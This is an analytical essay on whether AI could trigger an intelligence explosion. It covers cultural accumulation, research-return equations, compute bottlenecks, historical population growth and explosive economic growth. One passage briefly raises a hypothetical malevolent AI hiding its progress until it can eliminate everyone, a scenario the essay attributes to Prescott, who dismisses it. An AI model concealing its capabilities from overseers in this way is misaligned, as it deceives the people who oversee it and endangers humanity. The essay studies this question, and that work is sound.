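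He thinks people have even evolved to copy when they could work something out for themselves. In one experiment he describes, researchers showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake, holding it with the tines down so that many sweets slipped through. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, while the children tended to copy what they had seen.

MIRI makes a common argument for superhuman AI: better brains took humans far beyond chimpanzees, so a better mind could go far beyond humans. If Levy is right, this argument is weaker than it looks, because most of that gap comes from culture. Levy considers unaided human intelligence not much more impressive than a gorilla's. But the ability to accumulate culture is a feature of human minds. On Levy's account, a fairly small difference between the minds of two species was enough to start a long accumulation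 of culture in one and not the other. That looks like the kind of threshold Walsh allows for, and machines that learn from written records may already be past it.

Chollet and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang apply similar reasoning to the design of AI. Chollet holds that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able than a person to develop something greater than itself. Chiang argued in a 2021 essay for the *New Yorker* that recursive self-improvement takes place "at the level of human civilization as a whole". De Vries quotes this claim in *Until Its Time Comes* and mostly accepts it. On this view, self-improvement has been under way for centuries, and a cleverer machine merely joins the process. Vinding (2020) concludes in *When Machines Improve Machines* that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy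 can.

MIRI disputes what it takes to be the general premise behind Chollet's claim, that if humanity works hard at a problem, no single system can get much further on its own. It cites the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero as counterexamples. It also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Combining thousands of brains did not produce the equivalent of one brain thousands of times as good.

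These examples refute the general premise, but games are favorable cases for MIRI's argument. A Go program can test its ideas by playing against itself, while AI researchers have to run expensive experiments and buy chips that other people make. Thousands of people can also divide up a research field much more easily than the choice of a chess move. Chollet and Chiang could therefore be right about AI research even if they are wrong about problem-solving in general.

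### Giving machines a culture

Chalmers argued that AI can have a culture and a body if intelligence depends on them. He was replying to commentators who feared that AI would lack both. Engineers could put an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain. The simulation would need more computing power, and Chalmers allows an extra century for it in his rough timetable.

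Levy agrees that nothing in principle stops machines from acquiring culture. But the world keeps changing, so a copy of everything people know today would not be enough for long, and machines would have to keep accumulating knowledge. He expects that they could do this, and perhaps improve on the process, by testing cultural variants in simulation and keeping the successful ones. There would then be a cultural ratchet alongside the intelligence ratchet. So the importance of culture explains why one clever machine alone might achieve little, but it doesn't rule out an explosion among machines that have a culture.

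The economist Robin Hanson argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually increase humanity's collective intelligence by arbitrarily large amounts, even without help from AI. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, and that the resulting 90 points in 300 years might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. Culture may be more powerful. Hanson thinks it has already produced a gain as large as the difference between a mouse and a human, but that took about 100,000 years, and Chalmers found no argument that a similar gain would occur within a few centuries.

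### Who shares in the gains

Prescott counts AI as part of the collective, so his conclusion does not require humanity to keep up unaided. In one sense the conclusion holds easily, because a whole can do anything its parts can do, but it would hold just as easily if people contributed almost nothing. Suppose people supply 100 units of problem-solving and machines supply 1. If the machines grow to 9,900 while the people stay at 100, the collective becomes about 99 times as capable, and people's share falls from 99% to 1%. People are better off only if the machines work for them or teach them something.

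The step from "AI improves" to "humanity improves" therefore holds only while people share in the gains. Prescott considers the possibility that they might not, because a malevolent AI could hide its progress until it was ready to get rid of everyone. He dismisses this as anthropomorphism, since it assumes that machines would share the human instinct for tribalism. He also expects people to remain useful, because brains and bodies do many things well that there will be little economic incentive for machines to master. But people could also miss out on the gains without a malevolent AI, if a company or government kept its best systems to itself.

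Even if everyone has access to the results, people may not be able to absorb them. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a century of advances, including relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, lasers and computers, arriving in a single year. Any one of them might take a person years to understand. He hoped machines could explain new technologies to people, and thought it foolish to use any technology that nobody could understand.

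Levy suggests that machines would have their own reason to keep people involved. Individuals are bad at finding flaws in their own ideas but good at finding them in other people's, so groups reason better when their members disagree. Machines might therefore value people because human minds are very different from theirs, and people could learn from what the machines invent. Levy admits that machines might simulate this diversity instead, or that their progress might do people more harm than good. This reason to consult people also lasts only as long as they still have something to add.

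### One machine and a million copies

A comparison between a single machine and all of humanity should account for how cheaply people could copy the machine. Solomonoff noted that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train, but the next would cost very little because its owners could transfer the first machine's memory to it. He therefore distinguished a machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science from a collection of machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community. He thought it would take about ten years to get from one to the other by building 10,000 duplicates.

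In a field of 10,000 equally productive researchers, a machine that does the work of two would add only 0.02% to the total effort, even though it may have surpassed every human researcher. Five thousand copies would double the total effort. A million copies would add the equivalent of two million researchers, making the total 201 times the original.

Progress probably wouldn't be 201 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. MIRI guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress only 50 times. If the speed of progress is proportional to effort raised to some power, this guess implies an exponent of about 0.57. The table shows the example under this assumption and three others.

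| How progress depends on total effort | Effect of one machine | Effect of a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.02% faster | 201 times as fast |
| Power of 0.57, from MIRI's guess | 0.01% faster | About 20 times as fast |
| Square root | 0.01% faster | About 14 times as fast |
| Fourth root | 0.005% faster | About 4 times as fast |

Nobody measured any of these powers, and MIRI's guess is for faster researchers, who have less trouble coordinating than a larger number of researchers would. But in every row, the first machine to surpass a human researcher makes almost no difference, while a million such machines make a large difference. Growth picks up when the copies' combined effort becomes comparable to the field's, and when that happens depends on their price as well as their intelligence.

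Solomonoff put the cost of hardware with the computing power of a human brain at ten million dollars in 1985 and expected the cost to halve about every four years. At that rate, it would be roughly 10,000 dollars after forty years, and a million copies would cost about 10 billion. He later thought his 1985 figure might be three to ten times too low, which would raise the total to between 30 and 100 billion dollars.

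Kasparov's game casts doubt on arguments that rely on copies. If thousands of chess players could not combine into a better player than Kasparov, a million copies of one researcher might not combine very well either. MIRI attributes the players' failure to the slowness of human speech. Solomonoff similarly expected the parts of one large machine to have rapid access to one another's ideas in full detail. He concluded that a machine *n* times as large would be much more than *n* times as productive, but he had no such machine to test this on. Copies of one system might also share the same blind spots, and so lack the disagreement that Levy thinks makes groups effective.

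Chollet's main objection is that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck, and more copies do not remove this problem. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says these bottlenecks typically keep it from being explosive. MIRI accepts a version of this, guessing that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up today's research by at most a factor of five.

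Suppose machines can do 90% of the work of AI research almost instantly, and people have to do the rest at their usual pace. Progress can then be at most ten times as fast, no matter how many machines there are. If machines can do 99% of it, the limit is 100 times. Once they can do all of it, human labour no longer sets a limit, although slow experiments or a shortage of chips still might.

This is the best reason to expect a change near human level. The relevant level is the skill of the people doing the last part of AI research that machines cannot do, which may have little to do with average or even exceptional intelligence. Because AI systems have uneven abilities, they could be far better than any researcher at programming and still depend on people to decide which experiments are worth running.

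## What any driver of an explosion must do

If human level matters only because people are the current designers, the argument for an intelligence explosion can do without people and machines altogether. Something has to do the improving, and this driver might be a person, a breeding population, a company or a computer program. Whatever it is, an explosion requires four things:

1. The driver can improve something.
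2. The improvement reaches the driver itself, which then becomes better at improving things.
3. Returns to research do not fall too fast. These returns are how much further progress a given increase in effort yields as the field advances.
4. The cycle time, from one improvement of the driver to the next, is short.

The driver of an explosion must produce improvements that help it make further improvements. A drug company may find a better heart medicine, but heart medicines do little to help it find more drugs. A toolmaker who uses a lathe to build a better lathe can use the new one to build the next. Even so, progress may die out if each lathe is much harder to improve than the last, or it may be too slow to call an explosion. Chalmers's proportionality thesis combines the conditions on feedback and returns but leaves out how long each cycle takes.

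### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In symbols,

dA/dt = kA

where A is the driver's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it is rising, and k is the growth rate.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with A. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total, so A goes to infinity on a definite date. Solomonoff's computers, each designed in half the time the last one took, are an example.

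Exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. He cites a hyperbolic model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Some growth falls between the two. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of an ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the ability would overtake every exponential curve but remain finite on every date.

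### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^φ L^λ

Here A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

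Suppose first that effort is fixed because the improvements never reach the driver. The growth rate, (dA/dt)/A = A^(φ−1) L^λ, then falls as A rises unless φ is at least 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts φ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. A fixed number of researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress.

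Now suppose that effort grows in proportion to A, so that doubling the technology also doubles the research effort. With suitable units, L = A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^φ × A^λ = A^(φ+λ)

The growth rate is now A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, every doubling raises the growth rate and the next doubling takes less time. Solving the equation gives the time at which A becomes infinite:

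t* = 1 / ((φ + λ − 1) × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. For example, if growth begins at 10% a year and φ + λ is 1.5, then t* is 20 years. The first doubling takes about 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9, and the whole infinite series adds up to 20.

The next table compares three values of φ + λ. In each case the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| φ + λ | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain | Time to infinity |
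|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.2 years | 15.6 years | Never |
| 1 | 3.7 years | 7.5 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.8 years | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |

A driver slightly below the threshold can still improve a thousandfold in about five years. The threshold matters more for what happens after that. Being above it doesn't guarantee speed either. If the first doubling took 45 years, a thousandfold gain would take over 300 years even in the bottom row.

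Feedback can be partial. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links around each loop, then add the results for all the loops. In the research equation, if a 1% rise in A raises effort by only s%, growth accelerates when φ + λs > 1. If φ is 0.3 and λ is 0.8, the sum is 1.1 with full feedback (s = 1), so growth accelerates, but only 0.7 with half-strength feedback (s = 0.5), so growth slows.

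### Why nothing reaches infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes a real system would become infinitely capable. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why it could not: researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes two ways computing could grow. Engineers could turn a fixed amount of matter into better computers until the computers are as good as physics allows. Or they could turn more matter into computers, but the expansion can't go faster than light and must stop when the accessible matter runs out.

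A limit of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time. Ord uses the standard equation for growth with a ceiling, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The second term slows growth by only 1% when A is a hundredth of K, but by half when A is half of K. A hyperbolic model could similarly fit well for years and then fail, as did a 1960 model, cited by Thorstad, in which world population becomes infinite by 2026.

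How much room for improvement remains below the ceiling matters more than whether there is a ceiling. For AI software, Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research. That is a factor of between a million and ten million billion, a range so wide that it mostly reflects how little is known.

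### Cycle time

Suppose a driver gets 10% better in each cycle. After n cycles its ability is 1.1ⁿ times what it was, so a tenfold gain takes log 10 / log 1.1, or about 24 cycles. If a cycle takes 25 years, roughly a human generation, the tenfold gain takes about 600 years. If a cycle takes six months, the same gain takes about 12 years, less than half of one 25-year cycle. Even if the slower driver improved by 20% per cycle, a tenfold gain would take more than 300 years.

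The research equation leaves out this difference because it treats feedback as continuous, as if every improvement went straight back into research. Ord replaces continuous feedback with a series of separate steps and shows that ability can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many cycles fit into the time before it. The cycle time therefore has to shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total time finite. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so ability doesn't become infinite by any fixed date, however large the gain per cycle. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and even tiny gains are enough, provided that they add up without limit.

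Ord thinks cycle times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. In AI, a cycle can take decades for a successor to today's chip-making technology, months for a better way of training a model, or seconds for a change to the software around a model. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements soon unless the rest changes too. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can now take three months or more.

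If cycles have a minimum length and each brings the same percentage gain, growth eventually becomes exponential. Ord therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration while the cycles shorten, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. The machine-speed phase could be dangerous even though exponential growth never becomes infinite. For example, a steady tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

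### Ideas that get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). One of their main examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad cites their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept doubling transistor counts only by using far more labour and capital.

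One of Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find, and he cites evidence from medicine. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first. The remaining discoveries are harder whoever does the research, so artificial researchers would face the same problem.

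He is right about that, but falling research productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion. It is evidence that φ is below 1, whereas an explosion with full feedback requires φ + λ to be above 1. Economists often write the same condition as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the number of times output doubles when research effort doubles once.

Thorstad's example is well above that threshold. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. If productivity fell eighteen-fold while the pace held steady, research effort rose about eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing 21 by that figure gives an r of about 5. Chip progress still did not explode, because the feedback was weak and doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers.

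This estimate probably makes an explosion look more likely than it is. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and his co-authors measured effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. A driver that can multiply only its labour would get less from each doubling.

### Returns to AI software research

Software is a plausible source of strong feedback because developers can put a better program to work almost immediately. If a program becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it, so effort grows in proportion to A. Forethought argues that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research.

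In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI by comparing growth in the number of published papers with growth in how efficiently algorithms use computing power in training. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values both above and below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

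Chan and colleagues use these numbers to project progress if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and φ is −0.01, so φ + λ is 1.39. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each further doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, and after some 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. On the same numbers, A would become infinite about two months later, so the last part of the projection can't be right.

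An average λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. In Jones's model, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

The data are weak, and the estimates of r could be too high or too low. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from others, such as the computer vision techniques used in language models. Computing power also grew rapidly during the period, and Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent software progress may be due to the extra hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

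Computing power is a more serious problem, because researchers need it for experiments. Ho and Whitfill guess that it accounts for about two-thirds of the productive power of AI research inputs. They would therefore divide every estimate of r by three if automation multiplied the researchers while the hardware stayed fixed. Even the estimate of 1.9 for language models would then fall to about 0.6, well below the threshold.

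That correction depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues take the evidence to mean that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but might if small experiments are a good guide to large systems. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this.

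Thorstad objects that a single bottleneck, a process that resists speeding up, is enough to slow growth. This is true, but the size of the slowdown matters. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which labour can partly replace computing power. With one setting of the formula's parameters, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, which would still allow a year's progress in about 12 days.

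Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. The condition compares points with percentages, so it doesn't depend on where the index has its zero. They call the calculation rough, but it suggests that the feedback is too weak at present and is getting stronger.

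*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on research into ordinary software and finds the evidence inconclusive, but recommends preparing for hyperbolic growth. In a survey it cites, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high general level of ability.

Most of these models assume that a better system is equivalent to more copies of the old one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises this assumption for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper separates efficiency, the output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Estimates of r based on efficiency alone could therefore be too low, because they leave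 out the effect of AI becoming able to do new kinds of work.

### Thorstad's other objections

Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This demand is reasonable for the singularity hypothesis as he defines it, since nobody has measured returns over several orders of magnitude of growth. Chan and colleagues defend the weaker claim that AI could compress years of progress into months. Their evidence is preliminary, but this claim requires less evidence than the singularity hypothesis.

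Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person draws on a single moment, at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He objects similarly to Bostrom, who writes the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further gain. One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance is that developers could train a system on the entire Library of Congress instead of a small database. Thorstad accepts that this would help, but not that such gains would continue for long.

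Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a limited range can't settle the question, even if they show diminishing returns.

Thorstad's objection from physical limits starts with transistors, which are now only about ten atoms across and hard to power without overheating. This is good evidence that hardware will improve more slowly, but it is a weaker objection to growth in software. A physical limit also stops an explosion only when the driver gets near it. Hutter thinks computers are so far from the ultimate limits that reaching them would transform the world even without a true singularity.

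Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

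Ord does not mention Thorstad, but he explains why the results for games are misleading. Walsh's point about scales applies here because players are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This explanation does not cover weather forecasts, which are not measured in Elo points.

The four conditions avoid some of this dispute because they concern a driver's research output, and test scores matter only as a guide to that output. The conditions apply equally to a family, a factory and a computer program.

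| Condition | Question about the driver | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| It can improve something | Which ability does it raise, and by how much in each cycle? | Nothing grows |
| The improvement reaches the driver | How much does research effort L rise when A rises? | Growth depends on effort from outside |
| Returns do not fall too fast | With the feedback it has, is φ + λs close to 1 or above it? | Growth slows down, perhaps after large early gains |
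| The cycle time is short | How long does a cycle take, and how far can it shrink? | Growth may continue but take centuries |

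## Rapid growth without smarter minds

None of these conditions requires any individual mind to improve. A driver can also get better at making improvements by getting bigger, as a research field does when more people join it. The oldest candidate is the human population. More people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming and medicine keep more people alive to have further ideas.

### The population formula

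In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. Most animals multiply more slowly when they are crowded, because they compete for food. Von Foerster's team reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population would cope better with nature and grow faster. Their formula was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

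where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. On that date, Friday 13 November 2026, it becomes infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen.

| Year | Population from the formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
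| 1800 | 0.8 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

For three decades after 1960, the real population stayed slightly ahead of the formula. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the population diverged from the formula in about 1993.

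### Why population growth sped up

Von Foerster's team had no economic theory behind their formula. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one with two assumptions. The first concerns ideas. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if everyone has an equal chance of inventing something, technology A improves at a rate proportional to population p:

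(dA/dt)/A = gp

where g is research productivity per person.

The other assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology increases the population rather than income per head. Suppose landowners receive a third of all output. Output is then A × p^(2/3), and income per head is A / p^(1/3). If income always returns to the same low level, p has to rise in proportion to A³. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 3% more people, and population grows at the rate 3gp. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, which is hyperbolic growth. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, found support for the Malthusian assumption in differences between countries before industrialisation.

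In the research equation, the human population's feedback strength s was about 3. Kremer's data are consistent with a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2, so φ + λs comes to 4, far above the threshold of 1. This feedback was much stronger than most proposals for an intelligence explosion require, but population growth started at a rate close to zero. Kremer puts it at less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC and 0.037% a year from then until the year 1.

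He tested the theory on estimates going back a million years. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory predicts.

His second test compares five regions that rising seas separated when the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If ideas come from people, the largest regions should have progressed fastest. By 1500 the Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, which had no boomerangs or spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

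That is striking for five data points, but a large continent also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could be another reason size helped. The simple model also puts the population density of the Americas in 1500 at about a sixth of the estimate Kremer uses.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's explanation for the later slowdown starts with a limit on how fast families can grow. Inventors can improve technology faster and faster, so it eventually outpaces population growth, and the gains then raise incomes instead of adding people. Higher incomes lead people to have more surviving children when they are poor, but fewer once incomes are already high, partly because education and better wages make parents' time more valuable.

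World population growth peaked in the early 1960s, according to the biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). Von Foerster's team wanted governments to halve the birth rate. It has since fallen by slightly more than half, mostly without the taxes and laws the team discussed. The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

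The feedback strength has therefore dropped from about 3 to roughly zero, or below zero in richer countries with shrinking populations. With φ at 0.4, growth should slow. In Kremer's model, the long-run growth rate of technology is λ/(1 − φ) times that of population, so 1% population growth gives 2% technological growth and a constant population gives none. Rich countries have delayed this slowdown by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot pass 100%.

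### Hanson's growth modes

This history can also be described as a series of steady growth rates rather than a smooth curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), world output grows at one steady rate for a very long time, then moves to a much faster one. Hanson's preferred version has three of these steady periods, or modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
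|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size before it can start. Each mode in the table is more than a hundred times as fast as the last. After another jump of that size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought this could begin within a century.

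He calls this forecast fantastic, and it relies on very little evidence. Only two of his three jumps are between kinds of economy. The other is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of hunting populations, which he admits are not directly comparable. Another version of his model, which adds the modes together, fits the data almost as well and gives a next doubling time of between 18 days and four years.

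The industrial row also fits recent growth poorly. Hanson explained that the economy of his day doubled only every 15 years because it was still moving to a mode in which it would double every 6.3 years. On his figures, it should have been doubling about every 13 years by 2020, and speeding up. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 20 years. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the Enlightenment, so this one could too.

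### How good the early data are

Modern estimates of the world's population in 5000 BC do not rest on any census, and they are not independent of one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that a leading dataset takes most of its early figures from a single 1978 atlas of population history. Kremer used the same atlas. For the year 1, the atlas gives 170 million people, while von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million.

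Figures for early economic output are even weaker. Hanson (2000) explains that the economist Brad DeLong estimated them from population, using a relation between population growth and income that held from roughly 1850 to 1950. The output figures therefore aren't independent evidence for the population figures. DeLong warns in a paper at Equitable Growth that agreeing with other authorities does not make his population figures correct.

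Kremer reasonably argues that random errors in historical population estimates work against his theory. If historians underestimate the population at some date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Such errors could not have created the overall pattern, but they could easily hide whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Archaeological reconstructions for several regions fit jumps better, showing sharp rises when intensive farming began, then long periods of flat or falling population.

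Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* rejects the claim that growth rates rise in proportion to the size of the economy. A commenter replied that output would still become infinite at a finite date if its growth rate were proportional to any positive power of its size, and estimated that power at about 0.55 since 10,000 BC. The mathematics is correct, but the estimate still relies on the same early figures.

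### Whether history gets there anyway

The growth modes also support Hanson's objection to Chalmers that existing trends will lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over time, would add only about 90 points in 300 years. That is six standard deviations on the usual scale, so an average person would then be about as clever as the top one in about a billion people today.

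Chalmers was a little unfair, though, to say that Hanson gives no argument for a large enough speed-up in cultural and economic growth. Hanson argues that growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, so it may do so again. If the economy came to double every three months, it would grow a thousandfold in two and a half years. Chalmers's point about time therefore succeeds only if the next jump doesn't come. There have been too few jumps for anyone to count on another, but that only makes Hanson's argument uncertain.

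Hanson is less convincing when he suggests that IQ growth might speed up along with the economy. IQ scores have not kept pace with machines so far, and in Norway they have fallen among men born after the mid-1970s. His claim that civilisation's total capacity matters more than any individual's is stronger. The benefits Chalmers lists, such as curing all diseases and ending poverty, depend on what people and their tools can do together.

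### An economy that improves itself

Vinding addresses this point with an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design faster chips, which then go into the computers that design the next ones. Together, thousands of people and machines form a self-improving designer far more capable than any one person. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger.

Vinding adds that the self-improving system is the whole economy, since Intel depends on suppliers, power stations, universities and customers to improve its chips. If a million times as many programmers appeared overnight, hardware and energy would soon limit their progress. If everyone woke up with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster that morning and power stations no more efficient. Many machines already reach 15–40% of their maximum physical efficiency, so engineers can double that efficiency only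 once or twice more.

These are good reasons to doubt that cleverness alone would transform the economy within weeks. But the efficiency figures matter less over longer periods. A solar panel that converts 20% of sunlight into electricity can never become ten times as efficient, but a factory can make ten times as many panels. How fast output could grow then depends on how fast the economy can build factories and staff them.

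The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). In his model, everything depends on how easily computers and other information technology can replace ordinary inputs. If they replace labour easily enough, owners can keep adding machines without running into sharply falling returns, and growth accelerates. Several trends should then be visible in advance:

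- productivity and wages grow faster and faster;
- the owners of capital receive a rising share of income;
- information technology makes up a rising share of all capital;
- the amount of capital behind each unit of output grows at an increasing rate.

Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity were negative. In the United States, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but far too slowly for a singularity to be near. His data end before firms began to use large language models. The tests also extrapolate gradual trends, so they would give little warning if machines replaced labour slowly for decades and then quickly.

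### Labour that can be accumulated

Growth economists who take a new acceleration seriously mostly agree that what is missing is a workforce that grows with income. People save and invest, so capital accumulates, but they no longer have more children as they get richer. Each machine then has fewer people to run it, so output grows more slowly than capital. If capital earns 40% of income, each doubling of capital with the same number of workers raises output by only about 32%.

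A machine that can do a worker's job is both capital and labour. Doubling the number of these machines doubles both inputs, so output doubles too. If some of them do research, technology also improves, and output more than doubles. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes this as increasing returns to inputs that people can accumulate. The loop is the same as Kremer's, except that extra output leads to more machines instead of more children. It also avoids the demographic problem, because a company that grows richer has no obvious reason to buy fewer machines.

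This brings artificial intelligence back into an argument that had not needed it until now, but the machines do not have to be smarter than people. Machine copies of an ordinary accountant, electrician and laboratory technician would be enough, provided that machines could do nearly all jobs.

How fast such an economy grows depends on what each artificial worker costs. If a machine costs 40,000 dollars and earns 40,000 dollars a year after expenses, owners who reinvest everything can double their machines in a year. If it costs 400,000 dollars and earns the same, doubling takes about seven years. Hanson (1998) argues in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that high enough returns would produce a fast growth mode in which only the world's total wealth limits investment. Ordinarily, people's impatience to spend limits investment well before that point.

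In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this argument and nine objections to it, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They concluded that AI that could broadly replace human labour could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, but that high confidence in this was unwarranted.

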